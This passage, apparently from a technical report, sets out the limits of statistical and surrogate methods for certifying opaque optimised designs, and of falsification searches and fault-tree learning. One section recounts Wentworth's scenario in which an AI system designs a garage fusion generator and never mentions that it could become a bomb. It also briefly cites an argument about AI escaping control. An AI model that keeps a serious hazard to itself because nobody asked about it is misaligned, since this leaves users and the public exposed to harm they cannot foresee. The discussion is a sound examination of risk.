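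To show that the design is safe across the whole space, the reviewer can run it on a grid of settings. With a spacing of 0.1, every setting is within 0.05 of a run, so the design is safe everywhere if every run has a margin of more than 1 decibel. But a grid over ten inputs needs 10¹⁰ runs, which would take about 57,000 years at three minutes each.

She can save runs by concentrating on the failure boundary. One method starts with a single run at the centre of the space. If the margin there is large enough to guarantee that the whole cube is safe, or negative enough to guarantee that all of it fails, she stops. Otherwise she halves the cube along every input and repeats the test on each piece. The safe and failed pieces give guaranteed upper and lower limits on the failure probability p. Bousquet's review *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024) shows that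 after n runs with d inputs, the gap between these limits is at most a constant times n^(−1/(d−1)), provided that the margin is not too flat near the boundary. No other method can guarantee a faster rate under the same assumptions. At this rate, making the gap ten times narrower takes a thousand times as many runs for the amplifier's four inputs, and a billion times as many for ten inputs.

The only application Bousquet knew of was a toy problem with one input, where 32 runs showed that p, actually 0.21%, was at most 0.25%. That calculation used the exact value of L, which a reviewer of an opaque design would not have. Runs can prove that a proposed L is too small but not that it is large enough, because the output may change faster between the sampled points. Engineers can compute good upper limits on L for a neural network surrogate because they have its weights, but those limits don't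 apply to the design itself. The hidden pair described earlier has no finite L, because its output jumps by 1 when both inputs exceed 0.99.

### Monotone responses

Another assumption is that raising an input never increases the design's margin. If this holds for an amplifier's chip temperature and antenna mismatch, a safe run implies that the amplifier is also safe at every setting where neither input is higher. A failed run implies that it also fails wherever neither is lower.

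Suppose that temperature and mismatch are independent, that each is rescaled to be uniform between 0 and 1, and that raising either one never turns a failure into a pass. A safe run at (0.9, 0.8) then shows that all conditions with lower values of both are safe, and these make up 72% of the probability. A failed run at (0.95, 0.9) shows that all conditions with higher values of both fail, and these make up 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. So the failure probability p lies between 0.5% and 28%, with certainty rather than 95% confidence. Another safe run, at (0.7, 0.98), lowers the upper limit to 15.4%.

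The assumption also means that one run, with every input at its most harmful extreme, is enough to show whether the design is safe everywhere. The hidden pair happens to be monotone, so a single run with all three inputs at 1 would expose a failure that a thousand random runs together miss 90% of the time.

Bousquet collects results for monotone problems, mostly toy problems and one from hydraulics. For comparison, the last column below gives the 95% bound you would get from the same number of random runs if none of them failed.

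| True p | Inputs | Runs | Upper limit from monotonicity | Bound from clean random runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3 | 200 | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 200 | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 250 | 0.06% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 300 | 1.2% | 1% |

With three inputs, monotonicity gives a limit 75 times lower than random sampling does. With six inputs, in a problem where failure is ten times as common, the only remaining advantage of monotonicity is that its limit is certain.

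A single pair of runs in which the harsher setting does better refutes the monotonicity assumption. Confirming it takes a physical argument, which may not be available for an optimised layout. Heat and undersized tiles might cancel each other out, as in the earlier example, and a resonance at some middle temperature would also violate monotonicity. Bousquet finds the limit on steepness easier to defend in practice, and expects that either assumption will usually hold for only some of a system's inputs.

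### Error bars and the choice of kernel

Kriging, the surrogate that predicts a margin together with a standard deviation, assigns probabilities to how steeply the margin changes instead of setting a hard limit. Its kernel, the formula for how strongly the margins at two settings are correlated, determines how quickly the margin is likely to vary under the model.

Take the amplifier again, with an expected margin of 2 decibels before any run and a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer runs it at 80 °C and 100 °C and gets a margin of 1 decibel both times. The table gives the prediction for 90 °C under two kernels, which differ in the correlation they assign to temperatures 10 °C apart:

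| Correlation at 10 °C | Correlation at 20 °C | Predicted margin at 90 °C (dB) | Standard deviation (dB) | Chance of failure at 90 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 0.73 | 7% |

The two predicted margins are almost the same, but the chances of failure differ by a factor of more than a hundred million. The runs barely help her choose between the kernels, since the results are less than twice as probable under the smoother kernel as under the rougher one. More runs would help, and she can hold some back to test the error bars, but those tests check the kernel only where she makes them. If the response is smooth over most of the space and rough in one corner, the tests will favour a smooth kernel, and the surrogate's error bars will be too narrow in the corner.

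Some statisticians use kriging to estimate conservative safe sets, regions that lie wholly inside the true safe region with a chosen high probability. Bousquet reports that an adaptive version did very well on problems with few inputs, though it took about 200 runs on an industrial case with only two inputs. The chosen probability holds only if the Gaussian process that kriging fits describes the design well.

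### Limits on the effect of each input

McDiarmid's inequality, which the probabilist Colin McDiarmid published in 1989, requires no smoothness at all. For each input i, let Dᵢ be the most that the output can change when that input alone changes, whatever the settings of the others. If the inputs are independent, then

P(output exceeds its mean by a or more) ≤ exp(−2a²/D²), where D² = D₁² + D₂² + … + D_d²

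Suppose that 25 independent inputs can each shift the amplifier's loss by at most 1 decibel. Together they could shift it by up to 25 decibels, but D is √25 = 5, because the inputs rarely all shift the loss in the same direction. If the failure threshold is 10 decibels above the mean loss, the failure probability p is at most exp(−8), or 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. A threshold 16.1 decibels above the mean would bring p below 10⁻⁹, the aviation target. Showing that by sampling alone would take three billion runs without a failure.

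The reviewer also needs the mean, which can be estimated from few runs. By the same inequality, the probability that the true mean exceeds the average of 100 runs by 1 decibel or more is at most 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. At three minutes each, 100 runs take five hours.

Nearly all of the difficulty is therefore in finding D. Each Dᵢ is a maximum over every setting of every other input, so finding it requires searching the unsampled space. In the hidden pair, D₂ is 1, but changing X₂ has no effect while X₃ stays at its nominal value. A search that stops early can only underestimate D, which makes the bound on p too low. Even with the correct D, the bound for the hidden pair is 85%, while the true p is 0.01%. The inequality is useful when many inputs each have a small effect on the output, but nearly useless when a few inputs account for all of the effect.

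Even where it applies, it is not the tightest conclusion the assumptions allow. Houman Owhadi and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology developed optimal uncertainty quantification, which looks for the worst case directly. The analyst writes down everything she is willing to assume about the function and the input distribution, and a computer searches all the combinations of function and distribution that fit those assumptions for the one with the highest p.

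With a single input and an output range of D, the highest possible chance that the output exceeds its mean by at least a is 1 − a/D. For D = 5 decibels and a = 4 decibels, that is 20%, while McDiarmid's inequality gives a bound of 28%. The worst design's output is exactly at the threshold 20% of the time and 5 decibels below it otherwise. When a is larger than D, the true probability is zero, but McDiarmid's inequality still gives a bound of up to 13.5%.

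This method appeals to reviewers because it lists every assumption, so others can challenge them. If a reviewer drops every assumption about the function and keeps only her recorded runs, the worst case is a design that fails under every condition she did not test, and the upper limit on the failure probability p is 100%.

### Infinitely smooth functions

A reader might hope that enough smoothness would rescue the reviewer, since physical responses often have no jumps or corners. Novak and Woźniakowski (2009), in *Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable*, proved that it does not in general. They considered functions of d inputs between 0 and 1 that are infinitely differentiable, where neither the function nor any of its derivatives, of any order, is ever larger than 1 in size. The aim is an approximation with an error of at most ε everywhere, for some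 ε below 1. The theorem states that in the worst case this takes at least

2^⌊d/2⌋ measurements

where ⌊d/2⌋ is half the number of inputs, rounded down. A measurement can be a run of the design, but also a derivative or an average over a region, and the analyst can choose each one after seeing the earlier results.

Predicting zero everywhere guarantees an error of at most 1 without any measurements. For d inputs, the worst-case guarantee is no better than that with fewer than 2^⌊d/2⌋ measurements. Improving on it takes at least 32 measurements for ten inputs, 32,768 for thirty (68 days at three minutes each), about a billion for sixty, and about 6 × 10⁴⁸ for the 324 tile errors of an 18×18 layout.

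The proof is a version of the spike argument. Novak and Woźniakowski group the inputs in pairs, add the two members of each pair, and multiply any selection of the sums. With s pairs there are 2^s selections, and the family consists of all weighted sums of those products. If the analyst takes fewer than 2^s measurements, some nonzero function in the family gives zero on all of them. When this function is scaled so that its largest value is 1, its derivatives are also no larger than 1. The function and its negative produce the same data, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 1 for one of them.

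The theorem concerns accuracy at every setting for the worst function in the class. It does not apply to estimating p, an average over the input distribution, because random sampling needs the same number of measurements for this however many inputs there are. The functions that make the problem hard also multiply many inputs together. If at most two of the pair sums can appear in one product, the same argument for thirty inputs requires only 121 measurements instead of 32,768. The result therefore does not apply when a reviewer has good reason to believe that a smooth response involves only low-order interactions, though smoothness alone is not such a reason.

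### What certifiers want from a surrogate

Most surrogate estimates of the failure probability p come with a proof that they converge to the true value as the number of runs grows. Bousquet considers this weak support for certification, because nobody can tell whether a few hundred runs of a slow simulation are enough for the limit to apply. A certifier wants a guarantee that holds for the runs actually made. The most useful guarantee is an upper bound on p with the same order of magnitude as p, so that a design with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ gets a bound well under 10⁻⁴.

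One proposal is to make the fitted surrogate more cautious by testing it on n fresh random runs and subtracting its largest overestimate of the margin from all its predictions. A theorem then limits how often the shifted surrogate will still overstate the margin, whatever the number of inputs. But the required number of test runs rises quickly as the limit is tightened. It takes about 512 runs to establish with 90% confidence that the surrogate overstates the margin less than 10% of the time, and about 8,280 to establish with 99% confidence that it does so less than 1% of the time. Without a surrogate, only 459 random runs with no failures would show, also with 99% confidence, that the failure probability p is below 1%.

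Bousquet tried a related procedure, in which the shift is learned along with the surrogate, on small neural networks trained on 50 runs per input. The networks predicted the output well, but the "upper limits" were often wrong:

| True p | Inputs | Average estimate | Share of estimates below the true p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 11.2% | 8% |
| 10% | 5 | 13.8% | 17% |
| 1% | 4 | 3.1% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0.62% | 34% |

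For a one-in-a-thousand failure with four inputs, the average estimate was six times too high and a third of the estimates were too low, so an assessor would get a bad answer most of the time. Another method builds the caution into the fitting of a polynomial surrogate. Its estimates never fell below the true value in the reported tests, but those tests had failure probabilities of 5% and 10%. Bousquet remarks that the failure probabilities in research papers are still too high to represent severe industrial risks.

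He still considers such cautious surrogates the most attractive route to a guarantee. He also names reduced-order models as candidates, which simplify the equations inside a simulation and often come with a proven limit on the error. Researchers have done little with them for rare failures, perhaps because they build such models to reproduce ordinary behaviour. A reviewer of a pixelated layout might use one, since the simulator solves known equations of electromagnetism. She would no longer be treating the design as a black box, and any error limit would apply to the simulation, not the chip.

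### Searching for failures by optimisation

A reviewer can also search for a failure instead of trying to cover the input space. In falsification, a program scores each run by how close it came to violating a requirement, such as "the car's speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds". An optimiser uses the scores to choose the next inputs and stops when a run violates the requirement. Falsification needs no input distribution, and anyone can confirm a failure by rerunning the input that caused it.

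ARCH-COMP, a friendly annual competition, compares falsification tools on shared simulations of controllers for cars, pacemakers and other machines. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. Each of eight tools made ten attempts to falsify each requirement it was entered for, usually with up to 1,500 runs per attempt, and the organisers rechecked the submitted failures where their software allowed it. They did not name a winner because no tool did best throughout.

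One of the entrants' algorithms, Part-X, also estimates what share of the input space fails. It fits local Gaussian processes to the scores and gives a 95% upper limit. The table shows four requirements, with inputs in the competition's fixed format:

| Requirement | Attempts in which random testing found a failure | Best result of the other tools | Attempts in which Part-X found a failure | Part-X's upper limit on the failing share |
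|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.056% |
| After shifting into second gear, the car stays there for 2.5 seconds | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Last two of five cars regularly regain a safe gap | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Steam condenser's pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.0027% |

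The five-car example is the strongest evidence for optimisation. Each input has 40 numbers, a throttle and a brake setting for each of 20 intervals, and about 15,000 random runs found no failure. ForeSee, which concentrates on one part of the requirement at a time, found a failure in eight attempts, after 523 runs on average. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, also succeeded in eight attempts but needed only about 44 runs.

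Part-X's upper limits are harder to trust. It gave a limit of zero for the five cars, although ForeSee, CRLFal and others had found failures. It also gave zero for the gear requirement, although Part-X itself had found a failing input in every attempt and random testing needed only 74 runs on average to find one, which suggests that roughly 1% of the inputs fail. A reviewer who relied on that limit would have cleared the design. Khandait and colleagues report these figures without analysing them. One possible cause of the gear result is that the algorithm assumes a locally continuous score, while a gear is either engaged or not.

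Knowledge of the system can matter more than the search. GLLMPro, a new entrant, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose inputs, and it broke the speed requirement on its first run in all ten attempts. The prompt kept the signal names, so the model could presumably infer that full throttle and no brake would break the requirement. The benchmarks may also have been in its training data, since they have been public for years. A language model would have much less information to help it find an error in the width of tile 207.

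The steam condenser shows that a failed search is weak evidence that a system has no failures. None of the tools that tried it in 2026 found a violation. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2019) report in *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* that in an earlier round, four of the five configurations also found no violation in any of their 50 attempts. The fifth, a version of the tool S-TaLiRo, found one in all 50, after about 62 runs on average. It could choose the shape and timing of the input signal, and it combined a global search with a local one that followed gradients calculated from the model itself. When the rules fixed the format of the signal, S-TaLiRo found nothing either. Ernst and colleagues caution that nobody had systematically cross-checked that year's results. If this one is correct, a reviewer with black-box tools and a conventional set of test signals would have reported no violations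 in a system that can be made to fail within an hour or two of simulation, even at one run a minute.

Most of the failures in the competition are also easier to find than the ones a hazard analyst worries about. Random testing succeeded in every attempt on about half of the requirements in the fixed format. The tools stop at the first failure they find, so they would report only one of four separate failure regions. They also start every simulation from a specified condition and run it for between 10 and 100 seconds, so they cannot find failures that depend on a longer history, such as a hidden state reached only after a particular series of restarts.

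## Whether the study covered the right inputs and outputs

Whether S-TaLiRo could break the steam condenser depended on which input signals the competition's rules allowed, and every method described so far depends on similar choices. Someone has to list the inputs, give each a range or a probability distribution, and pick a quantity of interest. The list can omit an input that affects the result, a range can be too narrow, or the study can fail to measure the output that causes harm.

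### Why more runs do not help

Suppose the radar amplifier is also sensitive to strong radio signals from a phone lying nearby. The reviewer's simulation has no such input, so every run takes place without a phone. Say the amplifier fails once in a million draws without a phone and once in a hundred with one, and that a phone is close by 5% of the time. The real failure probability is

p = 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.000001, or about one in 2,000

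The reviewer's estimate converges on one in a million, 500 times too low, and further runs only narrow the error bars around the wrong number. Her sensitivity indices don't reveal the error either, because the phone has no effect on the simulated output.

If a share r of real use falls outside the range studied, n runs without a failure show only that the failure probability p is below about 3/n + r, so more runs cannot bring the bound below r. If r is 1%, the bound is still about 1% after three billion clean runs. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its velocity fell outside a range that was too narrow. A distribution with the right centre but too little spread also makes failures look rarer than they are. If the amplifier fails at temperatures at least four of the reviewer's assumed standard deviations above the mean, and the true standard deviation is 25% larger, failures are about 22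 times as common as she calculates.

A study can miss harm from an output it doesn't measure, even if the harm occurs in every run. Suppose the amplifier's layout also radiates at twice its working frequency and jams another receiver in the car. A reviewer who records only signal loss could run the design a million times under conditions that cause jamming and report no failures.

### The oscillator that was a radio

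*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the best-documented case of missing inputs. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but capacitors large enough for low frequencies are hard to fit on a chip. He therefore supplied only ten transistors, on a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any arrangement, and had a genetic algorithm choose the wiring. The algorithm built and measured each candidate circuit on the real board.

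Rewarding oscillation alone had not worked in preliminary trials, because a random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if the output was noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz the score was

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

Here a is the average amplitude and f the average frequency over 20 measurements taken 100 microseconds apart, and k is a scaling constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. Layzell had thought of one outside signal, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, and made the score just a at 60 Hz or below so that the algorithm would not mistake the hum for oscillation.

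Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some circuits scored well without oscillating properly. An oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. The scoring formula did not require a circuit to generate the signal itself, and these circuits seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Those signals stayed steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks of the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance that a radio receiver needs.

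Bird and Layzell found that the circuits depended on several other things in the room:

| Input | What happened |
|---|---|
| Radio signals from nearby computers | Some circuits amplified them instead of oscillating |
| A person's hand near the board | The output voltage of many non-oscillating circuits rose |
| An oscilloscope connected to the output | Circuits from earlier experiments stopped working without it |
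| A soldering iron on a nearby bench | Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged it |
| The order in which the switches were set | An oscillator that had stopped with the soldering iron would not restart in a different order |
| The individual transistors | Swapping them for nominally identical ones changed a typical oscillator's frequency by up to 30% |

A conventional test plan would vary the supply voltage, the temperature and the component values. It would catch the effect of the transistors, and might catch that of the soldering iron, which apparently disturbed the supply by tiny amounts despite heavy filtering. It probably wouldn't include the computers, the hand or the switching order. The oscilloscope is the hardest case because the circuit partly depended on it to work, so a thousand more measurements with the same oscilloscope would still have shown the circuit working.

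What exposed the radios was a different output. The score used averages, while the oscilloscope showed the signal itself, and somebody looked.

Simulation alone would not have revealed these inputs. Bird and Layzell simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected the board to have, and the simulated circuits did not oscillate. Once they suspected the oscilloscope, they simulated it as a resistor, and that simulation worked, which confirmed its role. They argue that the problem is general, because whoever writes a simulation has to specify how each outside influence acts on the device, and includes only the influences that seem relevant.

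Circuits that grow their own sensors are rare. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier example, an electrochemical device that the cybernetician Gordon Pask trained in the 1950s to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Layzell's circuits much more often depended on their surroundings in ordinary ways. His board's switches almost certainly contributed to the oscillators' behaviour, much as the unconnected cells did in Thompson's tone discriminator.

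### How a search exploits its simulator

Searches for pixelated radio layouts score candidates with simulations or neural networks, so errors in the simulator can affect the scores but stray signals in the laboratory cannot. Suppose a thousand layouts all lose exactly 2 decibels, and a surrogate predicts each loss with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1 decibels. The lowest predicted loss will be about 1.68 decibels, although that layout is no better than the rest. With a hundred thousand layouts, it falls to about 1.56. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The surrogate is as accurate as before on random layouts, but the search selects a layout with one of the largest errors, and a more thorough search tends to select a larger error.

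Real errors are usually worse than this, because they are largest where the training data are thin, and good designs tend to be unusual. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, call this problem in on-chip radio parts the "optimization illusion". A surrogate that is accurate on held-out examples predicts that a design meets its target, but the electromagnetic solver shows that it misses by a wide margin.

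*ShapeBench* (2026) compares NeuralFoil, a neural network that predicts the forces on an aerofoil, with XFOIL, a slower physics program. NeuralFoil's average error in drag is as low as 0.37% in ordinary flow and 2% after stall. But for the best aerofoil that a search found, the two programs differed by about 9% on the ratio of lift to drag, and for some designs along the way they differed by up to 18%. Part of this larger gap comes from dividing one prediction by another, which amplifies errors. In a car-design task from the same suite, the low-drag shapes had a rear end that drooped towards the road, which was physically implausible but scored well on the surrogate.

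The same pattern appears in power electronics, though the reference simulations are less certain. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of modules that switch large currents, the predictions were most over-optimistic, by about a quarter, for the designs with the lowest predicted stress in their ceramic layer. But changing the mesh shifted the simulated stress by between −15.9% and +15.1% at some designs, so some of the gap may come from the solver.

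The surrogate model in *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had no output for solver failure, so it could not predict which wings the flow solver would fail on. It was trained only on wings for which the solver had reached an answer, and it often predicted excellent performance for wings that the solver could not handle. When a search sent the surrogate's highest-ranked designs to the solver, only 0%, 26% and 37% returned a valid score at low, medium and high lift. A search that used each solver result to adjust its later proposals did better, at 4%, 77% and 77%. Yang and colleagues point out that a failed calculation doesn't prove that a wing would fly badly.

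#### A simulator with a known gap

The most direct test of a missing quantity comes from genetic circuits, networks of genes that switch each other on and off inside living cells. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) used a simple simulator to choose among 21,362 designs and scored its choices with more detailed simulators. The simple simulator predicts average signal levels but leaves out metabolic load, the burden a circuit places on its host cell. The study measures how far the chosen design falls short of the best available one, from 0 for no shortfall to 1 for the worst design.

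The simple simulator modelled signal quality but left out growth burden. For one yeast library, the average shortfall was 0.113 on signal quality and 0.801 on burden. Across all the libraries, the simulator's choice typically ranked above 93% of the alternatives on signal quality but above only 55% on burden, barely better than a random choice, which would typically rank above half.

More searching made this worse. Flynn had language models propose designs and gave them the simple simulator's scores as feedback. As the search intensified, the shortfall on growth burden rose from 0.558 to 0.674, while the same designs' shortfall on separating the circuit's on and off states fell from 0.313 to 0.199. The growth-burden shortfall therefore rose because the simulator left out burden, not because of optimisation in general. Flynn calculated the reference scores from laboratory measurements of single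 gates, so the gap between those scores and a real cell is unknown.

A search that stays close to a surrogate's training data can still find good designs, even if the surrogate is unreliable elsewhere. In one of two design tasks in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026), search with a rough surrogate alone did significantly worse than search with the accurate solver, but in the other it still found good designs. The paper suggests that the second task's target was more common in the surrogate's training data.

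#### Simulated and measured loss

All these comparisons set one calculation against another. Physical measurements of optimised designs exist, but few test deliberate damage. *Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics* (2025) does. Its researchers used simulation to find the most sensitive regions of an optimised optical device, then built versions with one region altered and measured the extra loss of light:

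| Region altered | Extra loss at 1550 nm (dB) | Extra loss at 1310 nm (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | not reported | 1.24 |
| Region 2 | 3.65 | 0.76 |
| Region 3 | 2.34 | 0.37 |
| Control region | 0.32 | slightly below zero |

The simulation ranked the regions correctly, which supports using it for sensitivity analysis. But it underestimated the damage at the most sensitive spots at 1550 nanometres, partly because it left out reflections that occurred in the real device. A loss of 3.65 decibels means more than half of the light is gone. The table also shows that the results depend heavily on the output chosen. A reviewer who measured only at 1310 nanometres would have rated an error in region 3 as minor, although the same error removed over 40% of the light at 1550 nanometres.

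The usual explanations for differences between measured and simulated performance provide a list of inputs that the design search held constant. For example, *Inverse-designed photonic interfaces beyond eigenmode expansion limits* (2026) attributes the remaining discrepancies in a set of optimised couplers between optical fibres and chips to imperfect small features, rough edges, misalignment and uneven oxide thickness.

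If the reviewer fits a kriging surrogate to runs of the simulator that the designers' search used, her surrogate inherits the simulator's errors. Its error bars estimate how far its predictions may be from the simulator's output, not how far the simulator is from the chip. The search also selected this design partly because of the simulator's mistakes, so the simulator may be unusually wrong about it even if it is accurate on most layouts.

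### A question nobody asked

A study can measure the wrong outputs even when the design does exactly what its user wanted. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, imagines a user asking GPT-N, a successor to today's language models, for a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, and he publishes the plans, which give the world clean power but can't be withdrawn afterward. He never asks whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered that it could if asked, but his request didn't call for that information.

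Testing the generator would not help this user, however long he ran it, because the hazard does not appear in its operation. Wentworth concludes that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on a human asking the right questions, and that the problem grows with the complexity of what the system designs. He would prefer designers to build in the protection, as some table saw makers do with blades that stop on contact with skin. Designers would then have to get it right only once, instead of relying on users to get it right every time. If each user independently had a 1% chance of missing a serious question, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred users missed one.

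One reader of the post argued that nothing is inherently safe, so the scenario shows little without an estimate of how likely and how harmful such oversights are. The same reader thought accident rates had probably fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen and built tools to prevent them, and that this could continue. Others questioned the physics, since a weapon also needs materials and a lot of electricity, and governments watch for both.

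The reply about falling accident rates is strong for ordinary products, because their early failures are small and engineers learn from them what to measure next. It is weaker for a published plan that cannot be withdrawn, because the first accident may be large. The objection about materials makes this particular bomb less likely, but the unasked question remains.

Other critics read the story as one of misuse, in which the AI did what it was told and the danger came from spreading a dangerous technology. On that reading, the remedy would be to control access. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes a related case that the main danger of very capable AI is that it confers power and lowers the barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not a system escapes control. Wentworth replied to a proposal to restrict access that restriction is necessary but not enough, because a small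 group of well-meaning users might also fail to ask about bombs. The label matters little to a hazard reviewer, because the study left out the same output either way.

In the comments, Wentworth compared the difficulty to a cockpit full of switches and dials. Pilots learn a combination that extends the flaps and write it down. The same combination also retracts the landing gear during one hour of the week if one other switch is in the wrong position. Anyone who checks only the flaps will conclude that the instructions work.

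### What each remedy can catch

Four precautions help with some of these errors:

| Remedy | Missing input | Range too narrow | Unmeasured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests in varied surroundings | Yes, if the input differs between test sites | Partly, as far as the sites go | Only if somebody notices or records it |
| Deliberately widened ranges | No | Yes | No |
| A noise term for unexplained variance | Shows that something is missing, but not what | No | No |
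| Independent simulators | Yes, if one of them includes it | No | Yes, if one of them calculates it |

Physical tests can expose influences that nobody listed, but only if the surroundings change. Layzell's radio circuits would have lost their signal in a room without computers. If a harmful condition is present at one site in ten, a reviewer needs to test at 29 randomly chosen sites for a 95% chance of including it, and more runs at the same site don't improve that chance. Bird and Layzell note that organisms become specialists in stable environments and generalists in variable ones. By the same logic, varying the surroundings during the search should make the circuit less fragile as well as better tested.

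Widening the ranges is the simplest of the four, but it takes more runs. Doubling the range of each of ten inputs leaves the original region with only about 0.1% of the volume, and few random runs would land there. The reviewer can search for failures over the wide ranges and estimate their probability separately with the realistic distribution. She also has to check that the simulator is still valid over the wider ranges.

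A surrogate can include a random noise term for variation that the listed inputs do not explain. The reviewer estimates this term by repeating physical tests at identical recorded settings and measuring how much the results scatter. In a simulation that gives the same answer every time, the scatter is always zero, so this check cannot reveal a missing input. It also fails on hardware if the missing input never changes during testing, for example if a soldering iron that affects the design stays plugged in throughout.

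Even when the missing input does change, a noise term can badly understate the danger. Suppose an unlisted transmitter raises the amplifier's loss by 10 decibels in one run out of a hundred. This adds about 1 decibel to the standard deviation, which looks harmless. If the reviewer assumes the noise is normally distributed, she will calculate the chance of a 10-decibel jump as less than one in 10²², when it is one in a hundred. Plotting the residuals would show her the outliers.

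Independent simulators help when they differ in what they include. Flynn's best rule used 34% of the computing budget to re-score the simple simulator's top-ranked designs with a detailed one. This cut the average excess shortfall from 0.305 to 0.016, although Flynn picked the 34% using the same data. Variants of one model tend to share its omissions, and looking for disagreement among variants of the simple simulator hardly worked. Their spread had almost no correlation with the real shortfall. Of 608 selections designed to be cautious about that spread, 61 improved, 137 got worse and the rest stayed the same.

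Learning a correction from a few detailed runs gave mixed results. It recovered 77% of the possible improvement for growth burden in the yeast library, but in another library it chose designs worse than the simple simulator's best. A second check may also not be independent. Yang and colleagues put 1,913 failed wing shapes through the original meshing program that their procedure came from, and 1,912 failed again. They say this supports the procedure's consistency but does not validate it independently.

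The reviewer of a simulated design can prepare for questions about unmeasured outputs by saving the full simulation results. An electromagnetic simulation calculates the fields and currents throughout the layout, but most studies keep only the few numbers of interest. Saving the rest takes more storage but no extra runs. If she later learns that the car has a receiver at twice the amplifier's frequency, she can check the saved results, provided that somebody ran the simulation at that frequency. An electromagnetic solver does not calculate heat, so she would need another simulator or a thermal camera for that.

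## Whether a map of behaviour can fill in a hazard analysis

Suppose a reviewer has chosen the right inputs and outputs and fitted a surrogate that is accurate everywhere and runs in a millisecond, so she has a complete map of when the design fails. Her safety committee still expects a fault tree (the causes of one failure, joined by logic gates), a HAZOP (a list of deviations from the intended conditions) or an FMEA (a list of parts and how each can fail). She can try to fill in each one from the map.

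### From a failure region to a fault tree

The hidden pair, the design that fails only when X₂ and X₃ both exceed 0.99, converts easily. A million random queries take 17 minutes and return about 100 failures. In all of these X₂ and X₃ lie between 0.99 and 1, while X₁ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Resetting either X₂ or X₃ to its nominal value removes the failure, and resetting X₁ changes nothing. The reviewer can write down the tree at once:

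| Element | Entry | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top event | Y exceeds 1 | 0.0001 |
| Gate | AND | |
| Basic event | X₂ above 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Basic event | X₃ above 0.99 | 0.01 |

This is a correct fault tree, and an analyst can use it in the normal way. It has one minimal cut set with two members, so a safeguard that keeps either input below 0.99 prevents every failure. Engineers who know the surroundings can extend the tree downwards by working out what would push X₂ so high. But the tree has no entries between the top event and the inputs, because the map records only inputs and an output. An engineer's tree for a small computer has an entry for "processing unit fails" between the top event and the parts, which shows where a spare or an alarm could interrupt the failure.

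Most failure boundaries also don't line up so neatly with the inputs. Suppose a design has two independent inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and fails when their sum exceeds 1.9, so its failure probability is 0.5%. An AND gate for "both above 0.9" gives 1% because it counts many safe conditions as failures. "Both above 0.95" gives 0.25% and misses half of the failures. Ten AND gates arranged like a staircase, one of them "first input above 0.93 and second above 0.96", give 0.55%. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the ten cut sets all describe parts of a single cause, and another analyst would divide it differently.

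### Trees learned from failure records

Researchers have automated the conversion, mainly to save engineers from drawing trees for conventional systems. Their programs start from a table with one row per observation. Each column except the last shows whether a particular event occurred, and the last shows whether the system failed.

*LIFT* (Nauta, Bucur and Stoelinga, 2018) chooses causes with the Mantel–Haenszel test from medical statistics, which checks whether a link between two events persists among cases that are alike in other respects. This gives some protection against mistaking a coincidence for a cause. But according to a later paper by two of the same researchers, the table must already contain every intermediate event that will appear in the tree. A reviewer of a pixelated layout has no intermediate events to record.

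The later paper, *Fault Trees from Data* (Linard, Bucur and Stoelinga, 2019), removes that requirement. Its program is an evolutionary search, related to the genetic algorithms that produce pixelated layouts. It starts with two trees, one joining all the basic events with an AND gate and the other with an OR gate. It then changes gates, moves events and swaps branches at random, keeping the trees that classify the most rows correctly. The paper reports accuracy above 99%.

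Accuracy is a poor measure when failures are rare. If the records of the hidden pair of conditions come from ordinary service, a decision tree that never predicts failure is right 99.99% of the time. A reviewer with a surrogate can avoid this by generating her own data, with each condition present in half the rows.

The best evidence on how often such programs recover the true tree comes from Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic inference of fault tree models via multi-objective evolutionary algorithms*. They generated artificial records from each of six published trees with 6 to 13 basic events, for systems that included a pressure tank and a spread monitoring system. Their main example used 250,000 records. The records had to be error-free and include every possible combination of basic events, and the system had to be one that an additional fault could never repair.

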